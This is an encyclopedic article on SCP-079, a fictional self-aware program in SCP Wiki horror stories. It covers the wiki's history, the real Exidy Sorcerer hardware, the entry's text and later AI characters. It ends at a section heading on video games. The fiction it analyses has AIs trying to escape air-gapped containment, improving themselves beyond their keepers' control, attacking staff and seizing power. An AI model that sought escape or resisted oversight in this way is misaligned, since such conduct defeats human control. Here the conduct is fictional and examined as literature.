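# SCP-079, the SCP Foundation's "Old AI"

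## The SCP Wiki and the computer in the story

SCP-079, nicknamed "Old AI", is the subject of a short 2008 horror entry on the SCP Wiki, a website where volunteers write fiction in a shared setting. The entry describes a hostile, self-aware program on an Exidy Sorcerer, a real home computer from 1978. The program wants to escape, and the SCP Foundation, a fictional secret organisation that captures and studies abnormal objects and beings, keeps it off every network.

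### From one post to a website

The wiki grew out of a fictional internal memo about a killer statue, which a user known as Moto42 posted anonymously on 22 June 2007 to /x/, 4chan's board for paranormal stories. The statue, numbered SCP-173, cannot move while someone is looking at it, but when nobody is, it kills people by breaking their necks. "SCP" stood for "special containment procedures", the heading above the instructions to staff. The motto "Secure, Contain, Protect" was written later to fit the initials.

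Threads on 4chan soon disappear. LeJeune (2025) writes in *This Is Considered Normal* that the original thread was gone after two days and that readers were soon begging one another for copies. Someone posted another living statue on 5 September 2007, but most readers thought it was poor. Some users wanted no more objects because they had seen imitations overwhelm an earlier shared horror series, *The Holders*.

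Interest jumped in January 2008. According to the SCP Wiki's *History Of The Universe*, five large threads between 17 and 19 January produced a batch of new objects, and on the 19th a user opened a wiki on the hosting service EditThis to store them. The collection grew from fewer than a dozen entries to several hundred in about six months. Then the host, short of money, told many of its users to pay or lose their sites. On 19 July 2008 a contributor called FritzWillie set up the present site as a replacement on another service, Wikidot. On 27 July the contributors chose "Foundation" as the name of the organisation in the stories, after considering "organization" and "collection".

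In those months anyone could edit any entry, even without an account. A vandal's attacks in October 2008 ended anonymous editing. An informant in USC Digital Folklore Archives' *The Backrooms*, an interview about a later internet horror story, calls the SCP archive "a completely open database". That description fits 2008 better than the years since, because writers now have to apply for membership and pages with too many negative votes get deleted. By July 2026 the site had articles on more than 10,400 objects.

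### The form of an entry

An entry is a report on one object, written as if by a Foundation employee for colleagues. It opens with the object's number and its object class, a label for how hard the object is to contain. The three classic labels are Safe, Euclid and Keter, and the SCP Wiki's history explains them with a locked box. A Safe object stays in the box, a Euclid object behaves unpredictably inside it, and a Keter object gets out. The class does not measure how much harm an object could do, so a bomb that never goes off by itself could count as Safe.

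The containment procedures follow the class and set out how staff must keep the object. The description comes next, so readers learn the precautions before the reason for them. Many entries end with addenda, notes that add an interview, a test or an incident. LeJeune traces these to 4chan's limit on the length of a post, which led writers to continue their reports in further posts that they at first labelled "Errata". An addendum often has a date, but the date belongs to the story and need not match the day the text was really added. Writers also black out names and places, as a censor would. In the copy of SCP-079 on the gaming site EVE-KILL, for example, black blocks replace the name of the computer's dead owner.

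None of this was settled when the first entries went up. In March 2008 a user called Aiden offered to go through the whole collection. Aiden complained that reports were missing their object class or had the wrong one, that they overused capitals and the word "terminated", and that some gave measurements to eight decimal places of a centimetre. The only recorded reply was a cheerful go-ahead.

The early history of SCP-173 is the best evidence of why a flat official report can be frightening, because two versions survive and one displaced the other. Moto42's first draft called the statue "malevolent", spoke of its "weakness", and had the staff admit that they did not want to find out where the filth on the floor came from. Other users cut nearly all of that. In their version, people outside the room hear scraping stone when no one is inside, and the report says "This is considered normal".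 Staff must tell a supervisor if the noise changes. The shorter version replaced the draft so thoroughly that when somebody reposted the draft, readers took it for a bad imitation.

The revised text leaves the reader to infer what has happened. Describing the scraping as normal implies that someone has been listening to it for a long time, and a rule that three people must enter together suggests that smaller groups came to harm. LeJeune adds that in ordinary horror the monster must finally lose, so the author has to invent a weakness for it, whereas an object in storage can stay as dangerous as it was on the first line. Gita Jackson, in the games magazine *Kotaku*, attributed the fear to what might happen if the statue escaped. Winston Cook-Wilson, in *Inverse*, compared the entries with the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, which also describe horrors in detached, scholarly prose.

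LeJeune strongly favors restraint and thinks the wiki later abandoned it, but some of the evidence in the same history weakens the argument. One early reader dismissed SCP-173 as "an official report written by a high-schooler". Many of the people who asked for it again on 4chan wanted the picture, a disturbing photograph of a sculpture by the Japanese artist Izumi Katō, rather than the text. The flat style clearly worked on many readers, but the photograph helped.

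The first SCP wiki was partly a hoax. Its founder wrote on the "About" page that the documents should seem to come from a secret government archive, and that the site had succeeded if a reader "believed for a second that this was real". The story suits that aim well because its computer is a real model that museums own.

### Licence, continuity and the missing author

The wiki's text is under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0 licence unless a page is marked otherwise. Anyone may copy it, change it and sell the result, provided they credit the source and release their own version on the same terms. The staff chose this licence largely by accident, because it was Wikidot's default for new sites at the time. The licence became an issue in July 2026, when the film company A24 took on a horror film based on the Foundation and the wiki's staff objected that A24 could hold no exclusive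 rights in anything related to the project. The two sides were still in talks in October.

Contributors are just as free to change the facts of the fiction, because the wiki has no official continuity. Groups of writers make their own, which they call "canons", and readers may accept or ignore any of them. Early users on 4chan went further and wanted as few links between objects as possible, again with *The Holders* in mind. SCP-079 is nevertheless linked to SCP-682, a murderous reptile from another entry, and spends 43 minutes in a room with it in the copy on the gaming site GamingLight. But later authors can disregard that meeting. One story can let the computer escape and another can keep it in storage without either being wrong. This matters when looking for the influence of SCP-079 on later AI characters, because writers on the wiki don't have to follow its entry or even have read it.

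SCP-079's author is unknown. The wiki keeps a list of authors for pages whose Wikidot records are missing or wrong. When the list outgrew Wikidot's page limit, it moved to a documentation site called SCUTTLE, which has an old copy with entries as late as June 2023. That copy credits SCP-079 to "Unknown Author" and gives no date. Eighteen other entries numbered below 100 have the same label. No later attribution has been found.

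The gap resulted from the move in July 2008. FritzWillie described the method as "copy and pasting", and other volunteers moved hundreds of pages by hand or with a small program. The old site disappeared that September, along with its page histories. TV Tropes' *Recap Index*, a fan-made guide to the entries, also attributes the loss of several early authors' names and dates to the move. As a result, people who reuse SCP-079 have no individual to name, although the licence requires credit.

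SCP-079 may have had more than one author. Ten of the nineteen "Unknown Author" entries also have a named rewriter. SCP-079 has none, but the list covers only major rewrites, so smaller anonymous changes made in the open months of 2008 would not appear on it. The list dates SCP-682, the reptile, to 6 April 2008, so the passage in which the computer meets it can hardly be older than that, though the rest may be.

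### The Exidy Sorcerer

Exidy, a company in Sunnyvale, California, released the Sorcerer in 1978. Carleton University's *Exidy Sorcerer*, a page about the machine in its collection, credits the idea to Paul Terrell, founder of the Byte Shop, one of the first computer retailers. The computer cost $895, or $3,890 with a monitor and two disk drives. Its Zilog Z80 processor ran at 2.106 MHz and executed about half a million instructions a second. It took programs on plug-in cartridges, which Exidy built into the shells of eight-track music tapes.

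The hard limit was memory. Exidy's *Sorcerer Technical Manual* (1979) shows that the Z80 selects a place in memory by setting sixteen lines to 0 or 1, which allows 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, addresses. Each address holds one number from 0 to 255, enough for a single letter. At six characters a word, the full memory would hold about eleven thousand words of English, roughly a long magazine article.

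A running program could not have even that much. On the manual's map, the top quarter of the addresses belongs to an 8K cartridge, the 4K of built-in control software that Exidy called the Monitor, and the memory that draws the screen (1K is 1,024 addresses). That leaves 48K at most for RAM, the working memory in which a program runs and changes. The standard machine had 8K of it, and Exidy also made versions with 16K and 32K. A revised model, the Sorcerer II, went up to 48K, as Centre for Computing History's *Exidy Sorcerer II* records. For a machine with an expansion box, UvA Computer Museum's *Exidy Sorcerer home computer* gives 64K, the full range that the processor can address. (HomeComputerMuseum's *Exidy Sorcerer* has 4 to 16K for memory, but those are sizes that the manual lists for cartridges.)

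No self-aware program fits in so little memory, and the entry's author knew it. In the EVE-KILL copy, the software has outgrown what its hardware could handle "even in the realm of fantasy". This impossibility is why the Foundation would want SCP-079. The real computer's lack of memory also becomes a handicap in the plot, where the program can remember only the last twenty-four hours.

Most owners used an ordinary cassette recorder for permanent storage. The user typed a save command with a name and two addresses, and the Sorcerer wrote everything between those addresses to tape. Carleton University gives the speed as 1,200 baud, which here means 1,200 bits a second, so saving 32K took at least three and a half minutes. Floppy disks needed the expansion box. Anything not on tape or disk was lost when the power went off, because this kind of RAM needs current to keep its contents. In the story,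 the student who wrote the program in 1981 lost interest and left the computer in his garage for five years, but it was still plugged in, so its RAM could have kept its contents.

The Sorcerer had no network connection of its own, but a modem on its serial port could send data down a telephone line, which is how the program tries to escape in the story. Old Computer Museum's *exidy sorcerer* mentions that a 300-baud modem, the Pennywhistle, often came with the machine, and Computer History Museum's *Sorcerer computer* lists an acoustic modem among the items related to its own example. The port shared internal parts with the keyboard and gave trouble above 300 baud, and the first circuit board had serial faults that Exidy fixed in the Sorcerer II. At 300 bits a second, sending 32K takes almost a quarter of an hour.

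About 20,000 Sorcerers were sold. The machine did best in Australia and the Netherlands. In the Netherlands, the firm CompuData built it under licence, technical schools bought it with government support, and a user group published a monthly newsletter in two languages. American production stopped in 1980, a year before the fictional student began writing his program. The computer the author picked was thirty years old by 2008. Few readers could ever have used one, but anyone who doubted the report could look the machine up.

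An air gap is the physical separation of a computer from every network, and creating one for a Sorcerer takes little more than pulling out the modem cable. A boxed AI can affect the world only through a narrow, supervised channel, such as a keyboard and screen with a guard in the room. SCP-079 is both air-gapped and boxed, since it has no network connection but staff can type to it and read its replies. In GamingLight's copy, the Foundation stores it behind two locks and powers it with a small set of batteries and solar panels.

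## What the entry says and how its text has changed

The entry has fewer than a thousand words. A DeviantArt user called scp-096-2 posted a full copy in 2016, and an undated audio script, *SCP-079*, adapts nearly the same text for two actors and a speech program. The two copies agree on every event and figure. As in the entry for SCP-173, the narrator reports odd facts without remarking on them.

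### The garage and the phone call

A second-year college student writes the program in 1981. According to his notes, the code is meant to keep evolving and improving itself. He finishes it within a few months, tests and adjusts it, then switches to another brand of computer and leaves the Sorcerer forgotten in his garage for five years. Nobody at the Foundation knows when the program became aware of itself. The program realises that it has outgrown its hardware, and in 1988 it tries to move by modem into a Cray supercomputer. Somebody cuts the connection and traces the call, and the machine ends up with the Foundation.

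The dates don't quite match. Five years from 1981 or early 1982 would be 1986 or 1987, but the call comes in 1988. A computer forgotten in a garage would not normally have a telephone line either, so somebody, most likely the student, presumably came back and attached a modem. The narrator lists him as dead but gives no date or cause.

The call would also have taken about five hours at 300 bits a second, long enough for someone at the other end to notice, if the program already filled the 660k of working memory that the Foundation reports in 2008. The Foundation finds the entire AI on one worn cassette. At the Sorcerer's tape speed, 660k needs at least 75 minutes, so a long cassette could hold it using both sides.

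### The rules

The Foundation classes SCP-079 as Euclid and keeps it in a double-locked room in the general holding area at Site-15. Anyone with Level 2 clearance or higher may have access. Nobody may plug the machine into a phone line, network or wall outlet, connect a peripheral to it, or insert a disk or tape.

The ban on phone lines is a response to the events of 1988. The narrator doesn't explain the stranger ban on wall outlets. Electrical wiring can carry data as well as current, so the most likely reason is that the Foundation doesn't trust the machine with any wire that leads out of the room. That would also explain why it runs on batteries and solar panels.

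The keepers cannot strictly follow the rule about peripherals because they need a screen to read the machine's answers. They have connected a 13-inch black-and-white television, and they later add a hard disk.

### Talking to it

SCP-079 has passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. That is hard to believe from the two interviews in the entry, where the machine answers a few words at a time and includes bits of computer code. It can still hold a conversation, and the narrator calls it "very rude and hateful in tone".

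In the earlier interview, a doctor asks SCP-079 whether it is awake, and it answers, "Awake. Never Sleep." It remembers some logic puzzles from a few hours before, but when the doctor returns to them, it interrupts and demands to know why it is imprisoned. The doctor replies that it isn't imprisoned but just, after a pause, "in study". SCP-079 calls this a lie and adds "a8d3". When the doctor asks what that is, it answers, "Insult. Deletion Of Unwanted File."

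The code may be a memory address. Programmers write these in hexadecimal, or base 16, where a8d3 is 43,219. On a Sorcerer with 48K, that address falls inside the RAM. So the insult may be literal, with the machine using some of its single day's memory to hold something at that spot, perhaps the doctor's puzzles, and then erasing it.

The other interview takes place after the Foundation has enlarged SCP-079's memory. A doctor asks how it is, and it says "Stuck", then "Out. I want out." The doctor says that is not possible. SCP-079 asks for the location of SCP-682, and then of SCP-076-2, a humanlike killer from another entry. The doctor refuses to discuss either. SCP-079 repeats its insult and fills the screen with a large X made of keyboard characters, as it sometimes does when it refuses to speak.

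SCP-079 asks about SCP-682 because the two spent 43 minutes together after another object broke out. Observers saw SCP-682 typing, and the two exchanged "personal stories". SCP-079 no longer remembers the meeting, but it seems to have permanently stored SCP-682 in its memory, and it often asks to speak to "him" again. The narrator marks the pronoun with "[sic]", presumably because a proper report would call the reptile "it".

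SCP-079 misses somebody it cannot remember meeting, which makes it pitiable, especially when a doctor lies to it. Its bad memory also makes it menacing. Each day it forgets the previous day's puzzles and arguments, but it still remembers that it wants to leave and the name of a murderous friend. Staff cannot talk it out of escaping because it soon forgets what they said.

### The upgrade

Four dated notes from the O5 council, the numbered officials who run the Foundation, follow the description. On 27 January 2006 O5-4 orders staff to burn the machine, to remove any future threat "no matter how unlikely". The next day O5-9 cancels the order because a researcher wants to see what else the AI can achieve. A black block hides the researcher's idea.

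Two years later O5-4 signs the note that rescues the AI. It has been using its cassette more, and the tape will not last. Letting the tape wear out might have had the same effect as the cancelled order, but by 14 March 2008 staff have moved the program to a 700MB hard disk, which they deliberately slowed down. A general also decides to raise the working memory from 660k to 768k. Afterwards staff burn all the outside equipment and software they used. The AI notices the faster storage immediately and becomes more aggressive.

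| Date in the story | Working memory | Recall | Memory used per hour recalled | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 660k | 24 hours | 27.5k | |
| 14 March 2008 | 768k | 29 hours | 26.5k | The keepers |
| 28 April 2008 | 768k | about 35 hours | 21.9k | The AI |

At the original rate of 27.5k an hour, 768k would hold 27.9 hours, so the extra memory explains about four of the five hours gained in March. The narrator doesn't explain the remaining hour, which may come from rounding or the faster disk. Another possible explanation, though the author probably didn't work it out, is that the program itself took up about 142k and only the rest held memories. Both (660 − 142) ÷ 24 and (768 − 142) ÷ 29 come to 21.6k an hour.

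The AI gained the six hours by 28 April on its own, with no change to its hardware. The staff's best theory is that it has invented a much better way to compress its data. Compression stores the same information in fewer bits, for instance by recording "forty blanks" instead of forty separate blank characters. An hour of memory that took 26.5k now takes 21.9k, about 17 percent less. Unpacking the data before use takes time, and the staff find that the AI now reaches its memories somewhat more slowly.

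O5-4 reads this as a possible "singularity", in which a program repeatedly improves itself until no one can control it. The worry has some basis in the plot. The student designed the program to improve itself, and it did so without help six weeks after its keepers gave it more room.

The numbers are much less alarming. Recall rose by 21 percent in both March and April, but the keepers caused nearly all of the March gain. That leaves one improvement by the AI itself, which is not enough to show a trend. If the AI repeated it every six weeks, recall would double about every five and a half months, but the council's 2008 notes stop there. A runaway also needs each gain to help produce the next. Remembering 35 hours instead of 29 might help the AI a little in inventing a better compression scheme, but data can only shrink so far before information is lost. O5-4 has good reason to order close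 monitoring, though there is no evidence yet of a runaway.

It is unclear from the notes why SCP-079 doesn't save all its memories to the disk. At 27.5k an hour, 700MB would hold about three years of them. SCP-079 can evidently save things permanently, because it stored SCP-682 in its memory. Perhaps the disk's speed limit prevents it from saving everything else.

The memory figures don't fit a real Sorcerer, because 660k is more than ten times the processor's limit of 64K. A Z80 can use more only with extra circuitry that swaps blocks of memory in and out of its reach, and the narrator mentions none. The author probably didn't check the limit. According to the SCP Wiki's history, many writers in those months "casually disregarded basic science and mathematics". The excess could instead be part of the anomaly, but the general orders another 108k as if the machine had empty sockets.

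The entry's advice that researchers wait 24 hours before trying again when SCP-079 shows its X also seems out of date. When the machine's memory lasted 24 hours, that wait would have let it forget the quarrel, but after the upgrade it would still remember.

### The lost months of 2008

The earliest version of the text disappeared with the first site's page histories. The present site records revisions, but an older entry's record can start only with the move to that site, which contributors finished on 26 July 2008, according to LeJeune. Archive Team's *SCP Foundation* notes that outside archives of the wiki usually hold only the current version of each article, so they are little help with older wording.

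The notes of March and April 2008 probably come from the first site, since both dates fall within the short time it existed. Users there often left "O5 notes" at the end of articles, and all four of SCP-079's notes take that form. Contributors were also revising old material that spring. The attribution list that SCUTTLE preserves records changes to another early entry, SCP-006, on 4 and 12 April.

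The dates on the notes don't prove when they were written. The January 2006 notes are dated before the project began, so their writer must have made the dates up, and someone could just as easily have backdated the 2008 notes. The description still gives the memory as 24 hours and refers readers to the addendum for the rest, which suggests that somebody added the upgrade later and left the older paragraph nearly unchanged. But a careful author could have planned it that way, since real reports also grow like this.

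O5 notes on the old site became increasingly silly, until users who enjoyed the jokes and users who didn't were undoing each other's edits. The four notes on SCP-079 are all serious. A comment under the DeviantArt copy is more like the silly ones, forbidding Dr. Bright, a staff character in many of the wiki's stories, to play Space Invaders on the machine.

### The copies since 2016

Snarlax (2021) reposted the entry as *SCP-079* on GamingLight's forum on 11 October 2021, providing a third copy. Where the 2016 and 2021 copies overlap, the story's wording is identical, including an aside in the later interview about a doctor's redacted opinion. The audio script omits that aside and has "typing" instead of "Keyboard" and "SCP-076-2" instead of "SCP-076-02". Since the 2016 and 2021 copies agree on all three points, these small differences are probably the scriptwriters' adjustments for listeners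 rather than changes on the wiki.

Retellings change the text further. The SCP - Containment Breach Wiki, a fan guide to a game that uses the character, follows the entry's description almost word for word but gives the memory as 35 hours. Somebody moved the April figure into the main text. A reader who knew only that page could think the original entry had changed.

There is also no firm evidence that the entry's picture changed. The wiki replaced many old pictures to satisfy its licence. CGMagazine's *Infamous Creepypasta SCP-173’s Image Will Soon Be Removed* describes the photograph of the SCP-173 statue as the only one left on the site that broke the licence. If that is right, any picture then on SCP-079's page was allowed, either because the original was or because someone had already replaced it. None of the three copies preserves the official picture, so we cannot tell from them which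 happened.

### The flash drive of 2019

Snarlax's copy contains one addendum that the other two lack, dated 5 April 2019 and signed by O5-6. Because the hard disk is getting old, staff move SCP-079 to a refurbished 700MB flash drive that they have not wiped properly. The machine learns from the leftover files about SCP-4951 and cloud computing, "which appears to frustrate it considerably".

The joke depends on knowing *SCP-4951*, another SCP Wiki entry, in which a man's digitised mind lives in the cloud and can write parts of itself onto any operating system it meets. The Foundation holds 186 of its devices, which the mind says are about 0.085 percent of the total, implying a total of roughly 219,000. The mind predicts abnormal events and sells insurance against them, and the Foundation finds this so useful that its rules require the captured devices to stay switched on with unfiltered internet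 access. SCP-079, by contrast, tried to make a single jump to another computer in 1988, and the Foundation has kept it in a locked room and off every network ever since.

Whether this addendum ever appeared on the official page is unconfirmed. It may have, since it resembles the older notes, even in the blacked-out name before the O5 number, and refers to a real entry on the wiki. The 2016 copy is too early to help. The audio script may be late enough, because a neighbouring episode on the same website is called "Quaran-tainment", which suggests the pandemic year of 2020. The script keeps all four of the older notes and has nothing from 2019. Its makers may have cut the addendum or worked from an older text, or the addendum may not have been on the page.

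Snarlax also copied the entry loosely, omitting the 2006 notes and the whole of the earlier interview and putting the description before the containment procedures. Players on the GamingLight forum also write their own SCP-079 material. In the thread *AIAD testing log zeusaic 1 scp 079*, a member called Grizz80 marked a six-page account of a test on the machine in November 2022 and gave it 20 out of 20 for "lore" because everything agreed with the established facts about SCP-079. (The AIAD is the Foundation's fictional department for artificial intelligence.) A player could have written the flash-drive note too, although that thread is a year newer than Snarlax's post and concerns a test report, not the entry itself.

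SCP-4951's containment rules and description don't mention SCP-079. SCUTTLE's list records only major rewrites, so it would not show one added paragraph. The official page's revision log could settle the matter, but none of the copies includes it. Until someone checks the addendum against that log, it can safely be attributed only to Snarlax's copy.

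## Later AI characters on the wiki

SCP-079 is one of the oldest AI characters on the wiki. Several stories name it, which could support the idea that later writers modelled their AI characters on it. Entries that closely copy its situation (a hostile mind on confined hardware with no network) are harder to find, and no author is known to have credited it as an influence.

The lack of statements doesn't prove much, because borrowing is normal on the wiki. *The Unsung Muse of Speculative Fiction Is a Wikipedia Community* (2020), an essay on the science fiction site Tor.com, compares the entries to folk tales that anyone may rework and denies that this is plagiarism. Some contributors also care little about credit. LurkD, who made many of the pictures for one series of AI stories, tells other writers they can use them without asking.

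### SCP-079 in other people's stories

TV Tropes' *Characters / SCP Foundation* recommends covering only objects that writers have used as characters, for instance in at least four other stories or documents. The page includes SCP-079. "Outdated", a tale (the wiki's word for an ordinary short story), names the previously unnamed student who wrote the program as Micheal Kosniak.

In another entry, SCP-7579, the machine tries to have a researcher detained. SCP-079 is appalled by the researcher, Nathan Valis (also known as Placeholder McDoctorate), who has a long record of causing disasters when he works on malfunctioning anomalies. The joke relies on readers knowing the original entry, where researchers keep SCP-079 locked up. It also requires SCP-079 to be more talkative than it was in the original, where it answered doctors with "Stuck" and "Insult".

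The TV Tropes entry is partly sympathetic to the machine. It woke up in a bad computer that its maker had abandoned, so "one can hardly blame it for being angry".

The same guide describes SCP-079 as baffled by cloud computing and by SCP-4951, the digitised man. The 2019 flash-drive note in Snarlax's copy covers the same subjects. TV Tropes summarises the wiki, not a gaming forum, so the note probably did appear on the official page.

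### AIAD

The best evidence of SCP-079's influence is AIAD, a series about the Foundation's Artificial Intelligence Applications Division. The series is one of the wiki's official canons, which need at least ten articles by at least five authors, according to TV Tropes' *Recap / SCP Foundation*. SCP Wiki's *What Is This?*, a guide for the series' readers and writers, includes a history of the division in which the Foundation acquires SCP-079 in 1988 and founds the division a year later. The division's first task is to reverse-engineer SCP-079, or work out from the finished program how it was made. Somebody proposes a use for several lines of the code, but the guide gives that use only as "[REDACTED]".

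The division's AIs are called AICs, "artificially intelligent conscripts", and even within the story, not all of them descend from SCP-079. In 1978, the Foundation's IT department creates the first, an encryption program called 8-Ball. By 1985 staff suspect that 8-Ball has become sentient but can't confirm it. The department proposes a replacement, Glacon, in 1987, a year before SCP-079 arrives. Glacon isn't ready for testing until 1993, so he could contain some of SCP-079's code, and so could Grape, a later AIC that runs on the same platform. Alexandra, the division's most successful AIC, is a much less likely descendant, because her makers start in 2011 without any existing platform or template.

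The AIAD timeline doesn't mention SCP-079 again after 1989, even where it would obviously fit. In 1997 an army storms Site-15, where the machine is kept in the original entry, and a different AI is killed in the battle.

The guide is more explicit about influences from outside the wiki. It describes the rules built into AICs as "taking a page from Asimov", a reference to Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with built-in laws. The task force that sends AICs after hostile programs is nicknamed "Skynet", after the military computer network in the *Terminator* films.

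### Colleagues instead of prisoners

AICs work for the Foundation. Alexandra handles clerical tasks at Site-19, where staff productivity rises by 32 percent, and others patrol the internet because hostile programs there are too fast for people to chase. Unlike SCP-079, which must be kept off every network, these AICs need network access to do their jobs.

Each AIC has "Standard Principles" instead of an air gap. These are laws wired into it that it cannot break "by either choice or inaction". An air gap works regardless of what the AI wants or how clever it is, but it also prevents the AI from doing much for anyone. Built-in laws let the AI work, provided they are well written. According to the guide, some people question why the wording is so vague. The researchers and Alexandra, another AI, also keep internet-connected AICs "on a very short leash".

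The division also gives AICs a capacity for empathy, friendship and curiosity, because these traits make them easier to work with and control. Some develop close friendships or petty grudges that nobody designed. The guide tells writers that AICs are people, "just virtual people", although the Foundation's Ethics Committee does not recognise them as such.

The guide itself includes AICs, which chat in speech bubbles beside the text. One says it should find time to reread the whole series, then adds, "And done!" Another speaks in binary, spelling out "y2k" next to the heading for the 2000s. SCP-079 also uses computer code in conversation, but as an insult.

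AI characters who work as colleagues face dangers too. When Glacon becomes unproductive after the loss of Mnemosyne, the AIC who disappears in the attack on Site-15, the division removes the software that gives him a personality. SCP-079's keepers lock it up and sometimes lie to it, but they never remove its personality.

### HatBot

Of the AICs, HatBot comes closest to the older kind of story. The division develops him in 2005 as a trial model, officially Project EL-028-1125. He has "glaring flaws" in his virtual environment, and in 2007 the researchers put him in a humanlike robot body to understand them better. He then tries to harm several staff, badly damages the division's laboratories and the rest of Site-19, and vanishes.

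The Foundation investigates, suppresses all information about HatBot's generation of AICs, and shrinks the division. By 2009, the search for HatBot has become a low priority. Under a special emergency order, the Foundation brings back 8-Ball and Grape and adds Thorn, an AIC designed for mobile phones, to form the "Skynet" task force. The task force captures HatBot in 2016, and the Foundation detains him indefinitely as SCP-2522.

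In both his story and the SCP-079 upgrade, the keepers give a troublesome AI more to work with, and it becomes more aggressive. But SCP-079 only gets more memory and stays in its room, while HatBot gets arms and legs. The Foundation also built HatBot itself, so his attack is a failure of its engineering as well as its security. If he had Standard Principles, they didn't stop him. The timeline gives no reason for the attack, which makes it hard to take his side.

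Most of the AIs in the series are likeable, so without HatBot, the officials who call AICs liabilities would merely look prejudiced. Because other AICs catch him, his story also supports the argument for trusting AICs.

### Other AIs in storage

TV Tropes summarises three more AI entries set in the AIAD canon, none of them about a hostile computer trying to escape. SCP-2987 is a hard drive that turns AIs into souls so that its owner can trade them with soul-collecting beings. An AI on the drive refuses to be used as money and rebels against its creator. Unlike SCP-079, for which the Foundation is a prison, this AI finds refuge there by deliberately letting itself be captured.

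SCP-5560 is Corvus, who can predict anything in the next 48 hours if she has enough information. She can't stop predicting, which ruins creative work for her because she foresees what she will make. A programming mistake lets her refuse to tell anyone her predictions. She agrees to give the Foundation one a day but later gives none. The Foundation decides that the kindest thing is to put her in long-term storage, where she can't use her ability.

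SCP-2306 is a repair program on a flash drive. A company called Anderson Robotics made it from the soul of a man named Ian, who died in an accident. The company suppressed his memories and plans to mass-produce more programs like him. He crashes if he tries too hard to remember his life, and he has a near-death experience whenever someone unplugs the drive.

In two of these entries, as in SCP-079, the hardware is too small for what it holds. Ian's flash drive is too small for such an intelligent program, the soul-trading hard drive holds more than it physically should, and an Exidy Sorcerer could not hold SCP-079. The later entries explain this with souls and magic, while SCP-079's 2008 entry leaves it unexplained. The idea may come from SCP-079, but a mind too big for its machine is also an obvious way to make a computer abnormal.

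The nearest match in temperament is SCP-1633, a video game whose AI works out that a player exists and starts attacking that person psychologically. TV Tropes' *SCP Foundation provides examples of the following tropes* describes a hint in the entry that a finished version of the game might believe it really was a monster trying to break out of captivity. SCP-079 knows what it is and where it is, so even this likeness is limited.

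PALLIT.AIC, from one of the rival entries that share the number SCP-001, is nearly the opposite of SCP-079, which hates people but can do almost nothing to them. She is an art program who loves people, and her "father" sends her to the Foundation for discipline. Decades later, aliens kill most of humanity. PALLIT overthrows their leader, becomes a god and builds the survivors a paradise where happiness is compulsory. After a trusted human adviser rebels, she stitches the remaining people together into an artificial sun that burns forever.

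| AI | Maker | What it wants | How it is held | Is the reader on its side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-079 | A student | To get out | Locked room, no network | Partly |
| HatBot | The Foundation | Unknown | Indefinite detention | No |
| AI in SCP-2987 | A soul trader | Not to be sold | Foundation custody, by choice | Yes |
| Corvus | Builders of a fortune-telling AI | To stop predicting | Storage, as a mercy | Yes |
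| Ian | Anderson Robotics | To be helpful | On a flash drive | Yes |
| PALLIT | Her "father" | To make people happy | Eventually, nothing can hold her | At first |

The last column is a judgement based on summaries, and the full stories may be less clear-cut. Still, most of these AIs have a grievance against their makers that a reader could share. SCP-079 has one too, but it is a small part of the entry, whereas in SCP-2987 and SCP-2306 the maker is the villain.

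Physical precautions also vary among the wiki's AI characters, and some are looser than SCP-079's air gap. The copy of *SCP-1370* posted by DinosSFM (2017) describes a self-aware robot, built from electrical devices, that is classed as Safe and kept in a fireproof glass case. The Ethics Committee recommends a case large enough for the robot to move around in, and staff with Level 2 clearance may take it out when they like.

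### A reconciled SCP-079

*SCP-079.aic*, an unpublished draft on the wiki's sandbox site, applies the AIAD approach to SCP-079. In the draft, the machine has overcome its hatred of humanity and grown fond of the Foundation, which has made it an AIC. Staff check every week that it is working properly, has enough storage and is satisfied.

The draft's account of the 1988 escape matches the forum copy, *SCP-079*, nearly word for word, but the rules around the machine are different. In the original, staff need Level 2 clearance to visit the machine, while in the draft the machine itself has Level 2 access to the Foundation's systems. Their reconciliation has limits, since "under no circumstances" may the machine leave those systems, and the Foundation tracks its location at all times. The reasons for the machine's change of heart are "as of yet unknown".

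The draft shows that at least one contributor found it more interesting to apply the AIC model to SCP-079 than the other way round. Because it has no votes, it is poor evidence of what most contributors think of SCP-079.

### Machine-written entries

As of March 2026, the SCP Wiki's *Join the Site* bans generative AI for text and media, and applicants must promise not to post anything AI-generated or AI-assisted.

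After a trial of AI-made images in 2022, the SCP Wiki's *Discussion AI Content on the Wiki* proposed barring articles made mainly of AI text but allowing small amounts as a supplement. A later staff proposal banned generated text outright. It still permitted "Writing about AIs" and, as a joke, artificial general intelligence, "though the age limit would still apply here", referring to the wiki's minimum membership age of 18.

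Penalties were also mild at first. SCP Wiki's *Disciplinary action for posting AI-generated content* offered a choice between loss of membership and a week's ban for a first offence. A newer SCP Wiki proposal would punish a first offence with a permanent ban, because almost nobody who had lost membership over AI went on to write a successful article honestly. It would also drop the clause on stories about AI as redundant and confusing, though such stories would still be allowed.

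Proving that a text is machine-written is difficult, and one or two staff members sometimes decided cases alone. A proposal on the SCP Wiki staff site therefore called for a detection team whose verdicts would need at least three votes and a 75 percent majority. If the full team could not reach that majority, the verdict would be "not detected". Another staff draft, SCP Wiki's *Deletions Overhaul (05)*, mentions an "AI Team", so the staff evidently set up a similar team.

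On 1 March 2026 one contributor posted four entries in less than four hours. The SCP Wiki (2026) staff record lists reasons for suspecting AI use, including polished official prose alongside misspelled headings such as "DESCRITION". The contributor repeatedly denied using AI and claimed to have written the entries over nine or ten months. A reader reported that a detector had rated one of them 100 percent machine-written. The contributor replied that seven detectors gave an average of 47 percent, and that SCP-096, a well-known entry, had scored 95.5 percent. If that is true, such detectors are of little use on a site where people try to write like an official report. The staff banned the contributor permanently. Their suspicion may well be right, but the record contains no proof that AI was used.

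One of the four, SCP-9078, does not appear to descend from SCP-079, despite some similar wording. It is about a portable CD player from the mid-1980s that has no mind but wipes discs and stores their contents in an impossibly large memory. Both entries' containment procedures use the phrase "under no circumstances" to restrict network connections, though SCP-9078's allow them with a senior researcher's permission. The phrase is part of the wiki's general style, and two of the other suspected entries use it to forbid touching a scroll and going shopping with a credit card.

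## SCP-079 in games and the idea of a boxed AI

In its own entry, SCP-079 can do little except answer questions rudely and ask to leave. In two video games, it controls the building where it is held.

### SCP – Containment Breach

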